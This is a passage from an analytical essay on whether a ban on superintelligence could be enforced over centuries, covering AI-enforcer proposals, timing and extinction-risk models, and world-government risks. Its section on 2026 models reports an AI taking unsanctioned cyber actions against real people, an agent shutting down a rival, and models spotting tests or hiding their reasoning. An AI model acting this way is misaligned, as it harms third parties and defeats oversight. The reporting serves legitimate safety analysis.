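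Finnveden and colleagues consider, as an upper limit, assigning one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 10 billion people around the clock would cost about $880 trillion a year, around seven times the world's present output. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the annual cost would be about $4 trillion after thirty years, but a ban that froze chipmaking would slow the fall in price.

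Ten billion human-level AIs would also be by far the largest AI research workforce ever assembled, and could presumably build a superintelligence quickly if they switched from watching people to doing research. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution could manage with much less surveillance, but even a small fraction of that workforce would be dangerous if it were disloyal.

The enforcer therefore has to be trustworthy before the ban is secure, and building it is a gamble of its own. Suppose that a ban enforced by people has a yearly chance $\lambda$ of failing, that an AI enforcer has some chance of turning on its makers when they launch it, and that safety research lowers this launch risk at a rate $r$. If a faithful enforcer never fails, the best time to switch is when the launch risk has fallen to

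$$p^*=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}$$

With a $\lambda$ of 0.1% and a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, people should wait 46 years before switching, until the risk is 1.9%. The ban would then have about a 94% chance of surviving both the wait and the switch, compared with 80% if they switched immediately. If people kept enforcing the ban themselves, it would have a 25% chance of lasting 1,400 years.

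These figures favour the machine, but people who knew how to build a faithful enforcer might be close to knowing how to build a safe superintelligence, which would leave the ban with little purpose. Finnveden and colleagues give reasons to think the enforcer is the easier problem. It needs only human-level ability. It can be slow and expensive, because an institution that already dominates can stop anyone from using a faster, less trustworthy rival. It can also misjudge some borderline cases, as long as it stops every serious attempt. The plan makes sense only if there is a long period in which people can align an enforcer but not a superintelligence.

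### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an enforcer of this kind in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The AI would be connected to worldwide surveillance and control a vast number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, help to abolish disease and involuntary death, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

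Goertzel disliked the idea but thought the alternatives were worse. He believed that nobody could halt technological progress by ordinary means, that small groups would become able to do more and more damage, and that humans could not monitor them. He also opposed any permanent or very long restriction on technology, so his Nanny has a time limit. If people still did not know how to proceed safely after 200 years, they could launch it again.

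Goertzel's later *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* goes further and includes a Nanny designed to prevent superintelligence "eternally". The paper starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if superintelligence does not arrive in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or human-level AIs, have decided not to build it.

Goertzel describes his AI Nanny as only "somewhat" more intelligent than humans, but he also suggests that it might be as far above us as we are above apes. An AI that far ahead would surely count as a superintelligence, so building it would break the ban it was meant to enforce. *First human upload as AI Nanny* raises the same objection and proposes a digital copy of a human as a less alien enforcer. Such a copy would be easier to understand, but it would give one person's mind control of the world, and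 human minds change over time.

According to the LessWrong wiki page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the institute now called MIRI, argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a superintelligence safe. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a safe Nanny would be harder to build than a safe superintelligence. He thought preserving an AI's goals while it repeatedly redesigned itself would be far harder, and his Nanny would not be allowed to redesign itself that way. That difference matters, but the Nanny would still have to work out what billions of people would oppose, and a serious mistake by an AI that controlled the world could be as bad as one by a superintelligence.

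Goertzel also expected designers to write an AI's goals into it explicitly. He conceded that his plan might be much harder if AGI instead resembled a brain that its designers poorly understood. Today's leading models are not copies of brains, but developers train them instead of writing in their goals, and only partly understand how they work.

### Evidence from the models of 2026

Current models provide the best evidence on whether developers could soon build a trustworthy enforcer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's Claude models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

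METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capabilities could not make an AI enforcer safe, because it would have to be capable enough to police the world.

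It would also have to apply its founders' intentions to situations they never foresaw. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, finds that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves supervisors with less to read.

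A model's stated values can be a poor guide to its behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person, although it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately.

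An institution in which AIs supervise one another would also need them not to interfere with each other. The Japanese ITmedia report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* describes an experiment in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. According to the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August.

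Supervision can miss things for more mundane reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems. The search found three cases but overlooked some transcripts, and a fourth break-in, from January, came to light only after staff found the missing transcripts in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. No human staff could check records on that scale. But detecting a superintelligence seven months late could be fatal.

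There is also encouraging evidence from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers. However, the agents could measure whether a fix worked because these faults already had benchmarks, and nobody has a benchmark for loyalty to a ban over several centuries.

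Nobody designed these models to enforce a ban, and a civilisation with centuries to work on the problem could presumably build much better ones. The evidence is therefore a strong reason not to hand enforcement to AI now, but only a weak reason not to do so in the distant future.

### A world government without AGI

A civilisation could instead stop short of AGI and rely on a world government with human staff. That government would have no rivals, but its officials' views could still drift. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, might still be enough for extreme stability.

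Caplan's essay on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), suggests what that combination might include. Caplan thinks that better surveillance of the public would add little to a totalitarian government's control, since the Soviet government after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to such governments came from secret sceptics within the ruling party. A future government might find them with brain scans or exclude them with genetic tests. An inspectorate might be tempted to screen its own officials in the same way, because an official who secretly favoured superintelligence could do more harm than most outsiders.

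Totalitarian elites also lost faith because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A government could hide this difference by isolating its country, but the country would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no freer countries or rivals, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan remarks that "Avoid all change" is easier to apply than a rule against only those changes that threaten the regime.

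Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These figures are guesses, but if they are right, and if such a regime would be as bad as extinction, uniting the world to enforce a ban would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points, so removing a 20% launch risk would not be enough. Many supporters of a ban think the danger is much greater than 20%, and Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed.

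Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become once there were no free countries outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by its policies would have nowhere else to go. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom acknowledges that "all the eggs are in one basket", and suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies. People could then still make some comparisons between societies, and perhaps move from one to another.

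The overview *Stable totalitarianism* treats the danger as less pressing than some others because it would take several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, perhaps by capturing a world government, and then entrench itself. Creating a world authority to enforce the ban would make the first step much easier.

One reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib argued that a planned world government would at least have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. But if it were enforcing a ban on superintelligence, it could cite the threat of secret builders instead, since nobody could ever prove that there were none.

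A totalitarian government might not even enforce the ban well. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Caplan points out that people under such regimes are afraid to report bad news. An inspector who found a forbidden project inside a powerful ministry might not report it.

### Making a mistake permanent

An enforcer whose goals never change will also keep any mistake in its instructions. The founders might define superintelligence so broadly that the ban covered brain implants that people later needed, or so narrowly that it missed a new kind of AI. Goertzel raised the possibility that someone would notice a fatal flaw soon after the AI Nanny took over, when it was too late to fix it, but he offered no solution.

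As a remedy, Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a few endorsed processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, could change. Machines would prevent coups and secret projects, but voters could still change the rules. For a conditional ban, the endorsed process would be the procedure for deciding whether the conditions for lifting it have been met.

The ban would then be only as secure as that procedure. Suppose people vote every fifty years on whether to lift it, and each vote has a 2% chance of lifting it by mistake. Over 1,400 years there would be 28 votes and a 43% chance of at least one mistake. If lifting the ban took two consecutive votes in favour, and the mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 1%. It would fall less if a lasting shift in opinion caused the mistakes, since the same shift would probably affect both votes. Waiting another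 fifty years for the second vote would be a fairly small burden for people with such long lives.

Somebody also has to decide whether a vote was fair. An enforcer that controlled what voters knew could get almost any result, so it would be safer to let people count the votes and report the news. People would also want a way to switch the machines off, but anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence would try to take control of the switch.

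With such long lives, many founders would still be around centuries later to explain what they had meant, which makes a stored judge less necessary. But a founder might come to favour superintelligence after 800 years while a digital copy from the early days still opposed it. The institution would need a rule about which of them to obey, and the founder could reasonably object to being overruled by a younger self.

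Lock-in can happen in stages. Finnveden and colleagues describe a society that first makes itself stable for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and commits itself further as it becomes more confident of its values. A ban could work similarly, with fixed terms that people had to renew. This would limit how long a mistake could last, provided the enforcer let an unrenewed ban expire.

### Settlements around other stars

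Everything so far assumes that the enforcer can reach everyone. Messages within the solar system are fairly quick, with a radio signal taking 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. The nearest star is just over four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take eight and a half years. A message across the Galaxy could take about 100,000 years. Bostrom notes that a world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

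Radical life extension would make such colonies easier to found. At 1% of the speed of light, the journey to the nearest star takes about 420 years. Nobody today lives that long, but the journey would take less than a third of a 1,400-year life.

Earth could do very little about a distant breach. If settlers 50 light-years away began to build a superintelligence, the news would take 50 years to reach Earth, and ships sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 500 years to arrive. If the superintelligence sent out probes at 99% of the speed of light, they would reach Earth about six months after news of its existence.

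Each settlement would therefore need its own means of enforcing the ban. Finnveden and colleagues think that separate expeditions could use error correction to keep the same values, and could agree in advance on rules for settling any differences when they met. But every new settlement adds possible builders and raises the yearly risk, so extra settlements do not protect a ban the way extra copies protect a stored rule, which survives unless most of its copies fail.

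Competition between settlers could make this worse. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which colonists without a singleton race outwards and burn up the resources of space. In such a race, groups that devoted fewer resources to enforcing the ban could expand faster, and a group that built a superintelligence might expand fastest of all. Finnveden and colleagues expect less variation, because expeditions with stable values would have no reason to abandon them. That seems right if trustworthy machines go with every ship, but much less convincing if humans enforce the ban.

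The alternative is to forbid settlement, or to allow it only around a few nearby stars. This need not threaten survival for a very long time, since the Sun should leave Earth habitable for complex life for another billion years or more. But the civilisation would have to enforce a second ban, although ships are probably easier to detect than small computers. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 1% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world now uses in nearly three days. Such a launch would be conspicuous today, but perhaps not in a much richer civilisation spread across the solar system.

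No agreement on Earth could bind aliens. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a model in which humanity would probably not see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. If we met one that had built superintelligence and we had not, we would probably be unable to defend ourselves against it.

Human settlers are the more immediate problem. Finnveden and colleagues warn that global coordination might become permanently impossible if many independent groups left in different directions. To keep its ban, a civilisation would have to stop such groups from leaving until it had enforcers it trusted to go with them.

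## What waiting costs and when a ban should end

A civilisation that could enforce its ban for thousands of years would still have to decide whether it should. People who no longer age lose much less by waiting than we do, but some other disaster might kill them all first, and until they build superintelligence they go without any benefits it would bring. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That is still true of people who live for 1,400 years, though they die much later.

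### Extinction from natural causes

Humanity has never gone extinct, so the risk of extinction from natural causes can't be measured directly. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates an upper limit from how long humans have survived, assuming that the yearly risk is constant. Fossils show that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, reduces this probable upper limit to 1 in 870,000.

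Over 1,400 years, those three ceilings come to 9.5%, 1.6% and 0.16%. The true risk could be far below all of them.

One worry about this method is that only a species that had survived long enough to develop science could use it, so our long record might just be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if extinction were common, the survivors would mostly be species that developed science unusually fast, so their histories would be short. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year and science took a million years to develop on average, a typical species that developed it before going extinct would have existed for only about a thousand years. Luck could seriously distort the estimate only if science almost never developed early. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread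 in Europe. The low figures also fit the fossil record, which shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million.

The method covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Even natural dangers may have grown in some ways, since a government could mistake a small asteroid strike for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

### Dangers from other technologies

Human inventions probably add much more extinction risk than nature does, but the estimates are little better than informed guesses. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of extinction from engineered pathogens over the coming century, and two other researchers who call the chance extremely low. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, although in one model more than 5 billion people die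 after a war between Russia and the United States. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life and might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins suspect that the greatest danger may come from technologies nobody has invented yet.

An extinction risk of 1 in 30 per century is about 1 in 2,950 per year. If it never changed, humanity would have a 38% chance of going extinct within 1,400 years, and life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 950.

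Radical life extension could increase the danger from engineered pathogens, and a ban on superintelligence would do nothing to prevent that. Medicine that keeps people healthy for a thousand years requires a very detailed understanding of the human body, and some of that knowledge would help anyone who wanted to design a pathogen.

A ban could also prolong the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a common view that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which it will either be secure or have perished. Bostrom cites earlier work by Aschenbrenner arguing that faster growth could shorten this period, because richer societies spend more on safety. If that is right, a civilisation that halted most technological progress to protect its ban might remain at the most dangerous point.

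### When to stop waiting

Bostrom mentions a simple model for weighing these dangers against the launch risk, which Binder published in 2021. Unlike the timing model for existing people, it ignores how long anyone lives and looks only at whether humanity eventually launches superintelligence safely. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly background risk of extinction from everything else, and $S(t)$ the chance that a launch at time $t$ would succeed. The chance of a good outcome is $e^{-\lambda t}S(t)$, which is highest when

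$$\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}=\lambda$$

People should wait as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch, in relative terms, by more than that year's background risk.

Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its value each year. Waiting the first year raises the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, which far exceeds a background risk of 0.01% a year. After about 90 years the launch risk has fallen to 0.2%, and waiting another year would gain only about 0.01%. That roughly equals the background risk, so it is time to launch. The table shows how the best time to launch depends on the background risk. Launching immediately would give an 80% chance of success in every row.

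| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (likely ceiling for nature) | 177 years | 0.002% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 14,000 (near-certain ceiling for nature) | 97 years | 0.14% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 years | 0.19% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 2,950 (Ord's figure for pathogens) | 67 years | 0.66% | 97.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 years | 1.9% | 93.7% |
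| 1 in 100 | 4 years | 16% | 80.4% |

The estimate of background risk doesn't need to be very precise. Raising the risk 870-fold, from 1 in 870,000 to 1 in 1,000, only cuts the best wait to about a quarter of its length.

The bottom row also applies to a government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies. It would care more about that risk than about humanity's risk of extinction, and would want to launch once the launch risk fell to 16%. If a published safety technique cut the launch risk from 20% to 15%, that government would launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait for decades.

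Under the model, waiting for ever is never the best choice in a case like this. Slower safety progress lengthens the best wait, but only up to a point. With a background risk of 1 in 10,000, the best wait is 300 years if the launch risk falls by 1% a year and about 790 years if it falls by 0.1%. It never gets much above 800 years, and if the launch risk falls by less than about 0.04% a year, the best time to launch is now. It seems perverse that a total failure of safety research becomes a reason to hurry. This happens because the model counts only a safe launch as success, so a civilisation that flourishes for 10,000 years without superintelligence and then dies out counts as the same failure as one that dies out tomorrow.

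The answer is different for people who value their own years of life. With an annual background risk of 1 in 10,000, a member of the long-lived civilisation can expect to live about 1,230 years. A successful launch that removed this risk and changed nothing else would raise that to 1,400 years, which would justify a launch risk of up to 12%. If safety research could not reduce the launch risk below 20%, these people should never launch.

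### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known argument for a very long delay is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposes that people could one day settle the ten trillion or so stars in our supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small part of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1% of a billion.

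Critics of a long pause point out that this rests on four assumptions. The first is that the value of the future grows in proportion to its resources, so that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one. The second is that it doesn't matter much if everyone now alive dies and other people take their place. The third is that a year in the distant future counts as much as this one. The fourth is that the delay doesn't make the eventual civilisation any worse. The critics find the fourth especially weak. If a million years of cultural and biological change would leave the future just as valuable, they argue, there is little reason to worry so much about giving AI exactly the right values.

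Bostrom thinks his conclusion would hold if the future were discounted somewhat, but a constant annual discount rate would have to be extremely small. Even at 0.1% a year, raising the chance of success from 80% to 81% would justify a delay of only about 12 years.

Background risk is an even bigger problem for reading Bostrom's figure as advice to wait. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving 10 million years. That risk would cancel out a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of survival in about 8,700 years, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would do so in only a century. Bostrom's figure therefore shows that lost time hardly matters compared with extinction, but not that a civilisation could safely wait 10 million years.

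### What people would go without

In an earlier version of his essay, Aguirre lists what he thinks people really want from superhuman AI. The list begins with cures for disease, an end to ageing and new energy sources such as fusion. It goes on to redesigned humans and other organisms, molecular manufacturing, uploaded minds, exotic physics, and superhuman advice and planning. He also includes power, which he thinks drives much of the race.

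A long-lived civilisation already has the medicine that it might otherwise want from superintelligence. Aguirre argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that most of the other benefits could come from "Tool AI", systems that stay under human control because none combines high autonomy, generality and capability. He admits that progress would be slower and that later cures are "a real cost". But he sees an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing", since people who wait can still build superintelligence later and almost everyone will share in the rewards.

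That is too optimistic for people alive today. If people with an average of 40 years left waited 90 years, only about one in ten would live to see any rewards. In the imaginary civilisation, with its 1,400-year lives, 94% would, so Aguirre's argument fits that civilisation much better.

It is harder to estimate what the civilisation would lose by never building superintelligence, because the greatest benefits might be things no human has thought of. People who are already healthy and rich might reasonably decline to gamble on benefits that nobody can sensibly value.

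### Should the ban be permanent?

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if it killed no one. Permanent stagnation would qualify, however pleasant life was.

Whether a permanent ban would do that depends on what else people had to give up to keep it. His estimate of ten trillion lives a second assumes ordinary biological humans, so a civilisation that spread across the galaxies without superintelligence might still support that many. But if keeping the ban required confining everyone to the Solar System, the civilisation would give up all but about one ten-trillionth of those lives.

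In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say an endless regime would be "a poor choice" even if it didn't require controlling people's thoughts. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. They also reject the idea that society must either accept the danger now or fade out on a single planet. Some opponents of a long pause describe how people might fade out, coming over centuries to see technological standstill as natural and good until an outside shock kills them all or they evolve into another species. They don't think this is very likely, but a civilisation with a working ban would have to take it more seriously.

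Part of the case for a permanent ban is that even successful superintelligence would be bad. In *The choice before us*, the last chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that even in the best outcome machines would "think for us, plan for us, decide for us", leaving people as spoiled children. Safety research can't answer that objection, because it applies to a superintelligence that works exactly as intended. In an earlier version, Aguirre wrote of superhuman AI "Not now, perhaps not ever", but in the later chapter he leaves humanity free to go further, given strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue".

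One can also argue that a future without superintelligence is good enough if people have long, healthy and interesting lives. On a person-affecting view, nobody is harmed if trillions of possible people never exist, so there is no duty to fill the galaxies. But the people who do exist may change their minds, and what seemed good enough to the founders may seem cramped after 500 years. The argument is therefore a reason not to launch superintelligence now, but a much weaker reason to stop anyone from ever reconsidering.

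The strictest argument for a permanent ban rests on consent. If no generation may gamble with the lives of people who cannot agree to it, then no generation may ever launch, because there will always be children and people not yet born. But applied consistently, the principle also counts against the ban, which exposes the same people to centuries of background risk without their consent. A launch can't be undone, while people who defer leave their successors free to decide differently. This difference supports deferring for as long as the risk is high, but not promising never to launch, which would take that freedom away.

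### Bans that define the danger away

A ban that looks permanent can still have a way out in its definition of superintelligence. The British bill of September 2026 defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban, describes it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as swarms of autonomous systems that "no human can control".

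If the definition of superintelligence includes loss of control, even a permanent ban would allow a vastly capable AI that people could control. Developers would have a strong incentive to claim that their systems were controllable, and a court or regulator would have to decide whether they were. A conditional ban requires the same judgement, but a permanent ban would have no agreed procedure for making it.

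### Scientific consensus and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets two conditions for lifting a ban, scientific consensus and public support, but doesn't say who would decide whether they had been met. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

The later declaration *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", whereas the Statement, as quoted by Hardin, has "will be done". The change makes a large difference because scientists could agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a particular company or government would follow it, and under the Statement that doubt is enough to keep the ban.

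The "controllably" condition may be even harder to meet. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff work a hundred times faster, and who would soon do little more than approve whatever they proposed. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors". If he is right, no amount of research could satisfy the condition, even for a superintelligence that everyone expected to behave well on its own, and the Statement amounts to a permanent ban.

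Public support is easier to measure, since a government could hold a referendum. A poll quoted in the comments on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) found that 64% wanted proof of safety before anyone developed superhuman AI, while 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. That suggests many people would accept a launch if they trusted the evidence. But some people object for reasons other than safety. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include unions for actors and teachers as well as religious groups. An actor could be convinced that a superintelligence would not kill anyone and still worry about the future of acting.

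### A treaty body and a number

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would judge whether the conditions for ending the ban had been met. Those conditions include proven alignment methods and a single monitored project. The United States and China could each block the end of the ban, and the one that expected to do worse after a launch might block it for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

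The conditions would also be difficult to meet in practice, because researchers would have to agree that their methods work on superintelligence without having one to test. The treaty stops development before AGI, so they would not have anything close to one either. Pauses often become permanent by default, and if this one did, this difficulty would be a likely reason.

Easier tests might help. Scher and colleagues support their pessimism by pointing out that developers can't yet solve much simpler problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from lying to users. A treaty could require lasting success on those problems first. Passing would show that the field was making progress, though it would not prove that superintelligence was safe. Repeated failure would give governments a clear reason to keep waiting.

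Aguirre's proposal in *Engineering the future* is more exact. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. Engineers already give such guarantees for other dangerous machines. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide them for AI, beginning with simple properties such as a working off switch. It is much harder to prove that a superintelligence will do no harm, because somebody first has to write down what counts as harm.

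With a number, people would at least know when to stop waiting. In the example with a background risk of 1 in 10,000, they should launch once the risk is down to about 0.2%. Demanding near-certainty would make them less safe overall. If they waited 300 years instead of 90, their chance of a good outcome would fall from 98.9% to 97.0%, and after 1,000 years it would be 90.5%. The weak point is the justification for the number, because an estimate of 0.2% means little if there is a 5% chance that the theory behind it is wrong.

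### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present scientists could do this work however long they had, because science relies on trial and error and a first failure with superintelligence would leave no chance to try again. They propose using the time a ban provides to make some people much more intelligent through biotechnology. They have in mind researchers who would expect a project to finish on time and within budget only if it actually would.

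Long lives make the plan's delay easier to accept. A child whose genes were edited at the embryo stage would need about 25 years to become a researcher, which is more than half the time left to someone with 40 years to live but less than 2% of it for someone with 1,400. Long lives can't replace the plan, though, because 500 years of experience gives a scientist more practice at trial and error, the method that Yudkowsky and Soares distrust.

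The plan would also mean ending the ban on heritable gene editing in order to end the ban on superintelligence. Aguirre cites such editing as an example of a technology that humanity has chosen not to develop. He thinks human upgrades have enormous benefits and risks.

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence covers any intellect, not only machines, so a sufficiently enhanced person would count, although a ban that applies only to AI would not cover them. Unlike an AI, an enhanced person has one body and a brain that fits in a skull, cannot make a thousand copies of themselves overnight, and grows up among other people. A researcher somewhat cleverer than any living scientist would fall far short of the definition. But the plan needs a large improvement, and the larger it is, the less ordinary people can check the researchers' work. They would have to trust the researchers' judgment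 that a launch was safe, much as they would have to trust an AI's.

Enhanced people would also be the most able to break the ban. If there were a thousand of them, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of secretly building a superintelligence, the ban would have a 39% chance of failing within fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that such people would understand the danger better than anyone. That is plausible, but today's AI researchers are intelligent and still disagree about the danger.

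### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should work out what it values before it does anything irreversible on a huge scale. Ord calls this the long reflection, and MacAskill has said it might last a million years. It would address what a superintelligence should do, which the other proposals mostly leave out. People could still disagree about that even if they knew how to build a safe one.

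Nobody in particular would judge when the reflection was over. Philosophers have argued about ethics for well over two thousand years without settling much, so if the reflection had to continue until people generally agreed, it might never end. People might instead agree on a fair procedure for living with their disagreements, which would take less time and might be enough.

A million years is also far too long unless the world becomes very safe first. At a background extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would have a 68% chance of dying out before it finished reflecting. For a 95% chance of surviving, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 20 million a year. Ord does want humanity to reduce the risk of extinction before it starts to reflect. A reflection of a thousand years is much more realistic, and in a long-lived civilisation many of the people who began it would still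 be there at the end. It is uncertain whether they would be any wiser by then. They would also have to avoid enforcement that stops progress in philosophy and so shields its judges from new arguments.

### Does a way out weaken the ban?

A ban that ends when set conditions are met gives people who want superintelligence something legal to do. They can work on safety or argue that the world has met the conditions, whereas under a permanent ban they can only seek repeal or cheat. It also gives rival governments more reason to keep the ban. In the earlier example of a breach that nobody can punish, a state would break the ban if its chance of a lasting win was above 24%. If the hope of sharing in an eventual safe launch raised the value of keeping the ban from 3 to 4 a year, that threshold would rise to 35%.

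But the ban becomes harder to keep as its end approaches, because each state wants to be ready when it ends and is less afraid of a catastrophe. In the version of the example where being alive was worth an extra 5 a year, a 15% chance of catastrophe deterred any state whose chance of winning was below 32%. If safety research cut the chance of catastrophe to 1%, only states whose chance of winning was below 23% would be deterred. Progress on safety could therefore lead states to break the ban before anyone had agreed to lift it.

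Ending a ban when set conditions are met is still safer than ending it on a fixed date, because nobody knows exactly when that will happen, though a government that follows the research closely could make a good guess. The MIRI draft's requirement of a single monitored project is probably the best protection at this stage, because it gives every government a share in the launch and leaves them no race to win. The project would have to be ready before the safety problem was solved, while governments were still afraid enough to agree to it.
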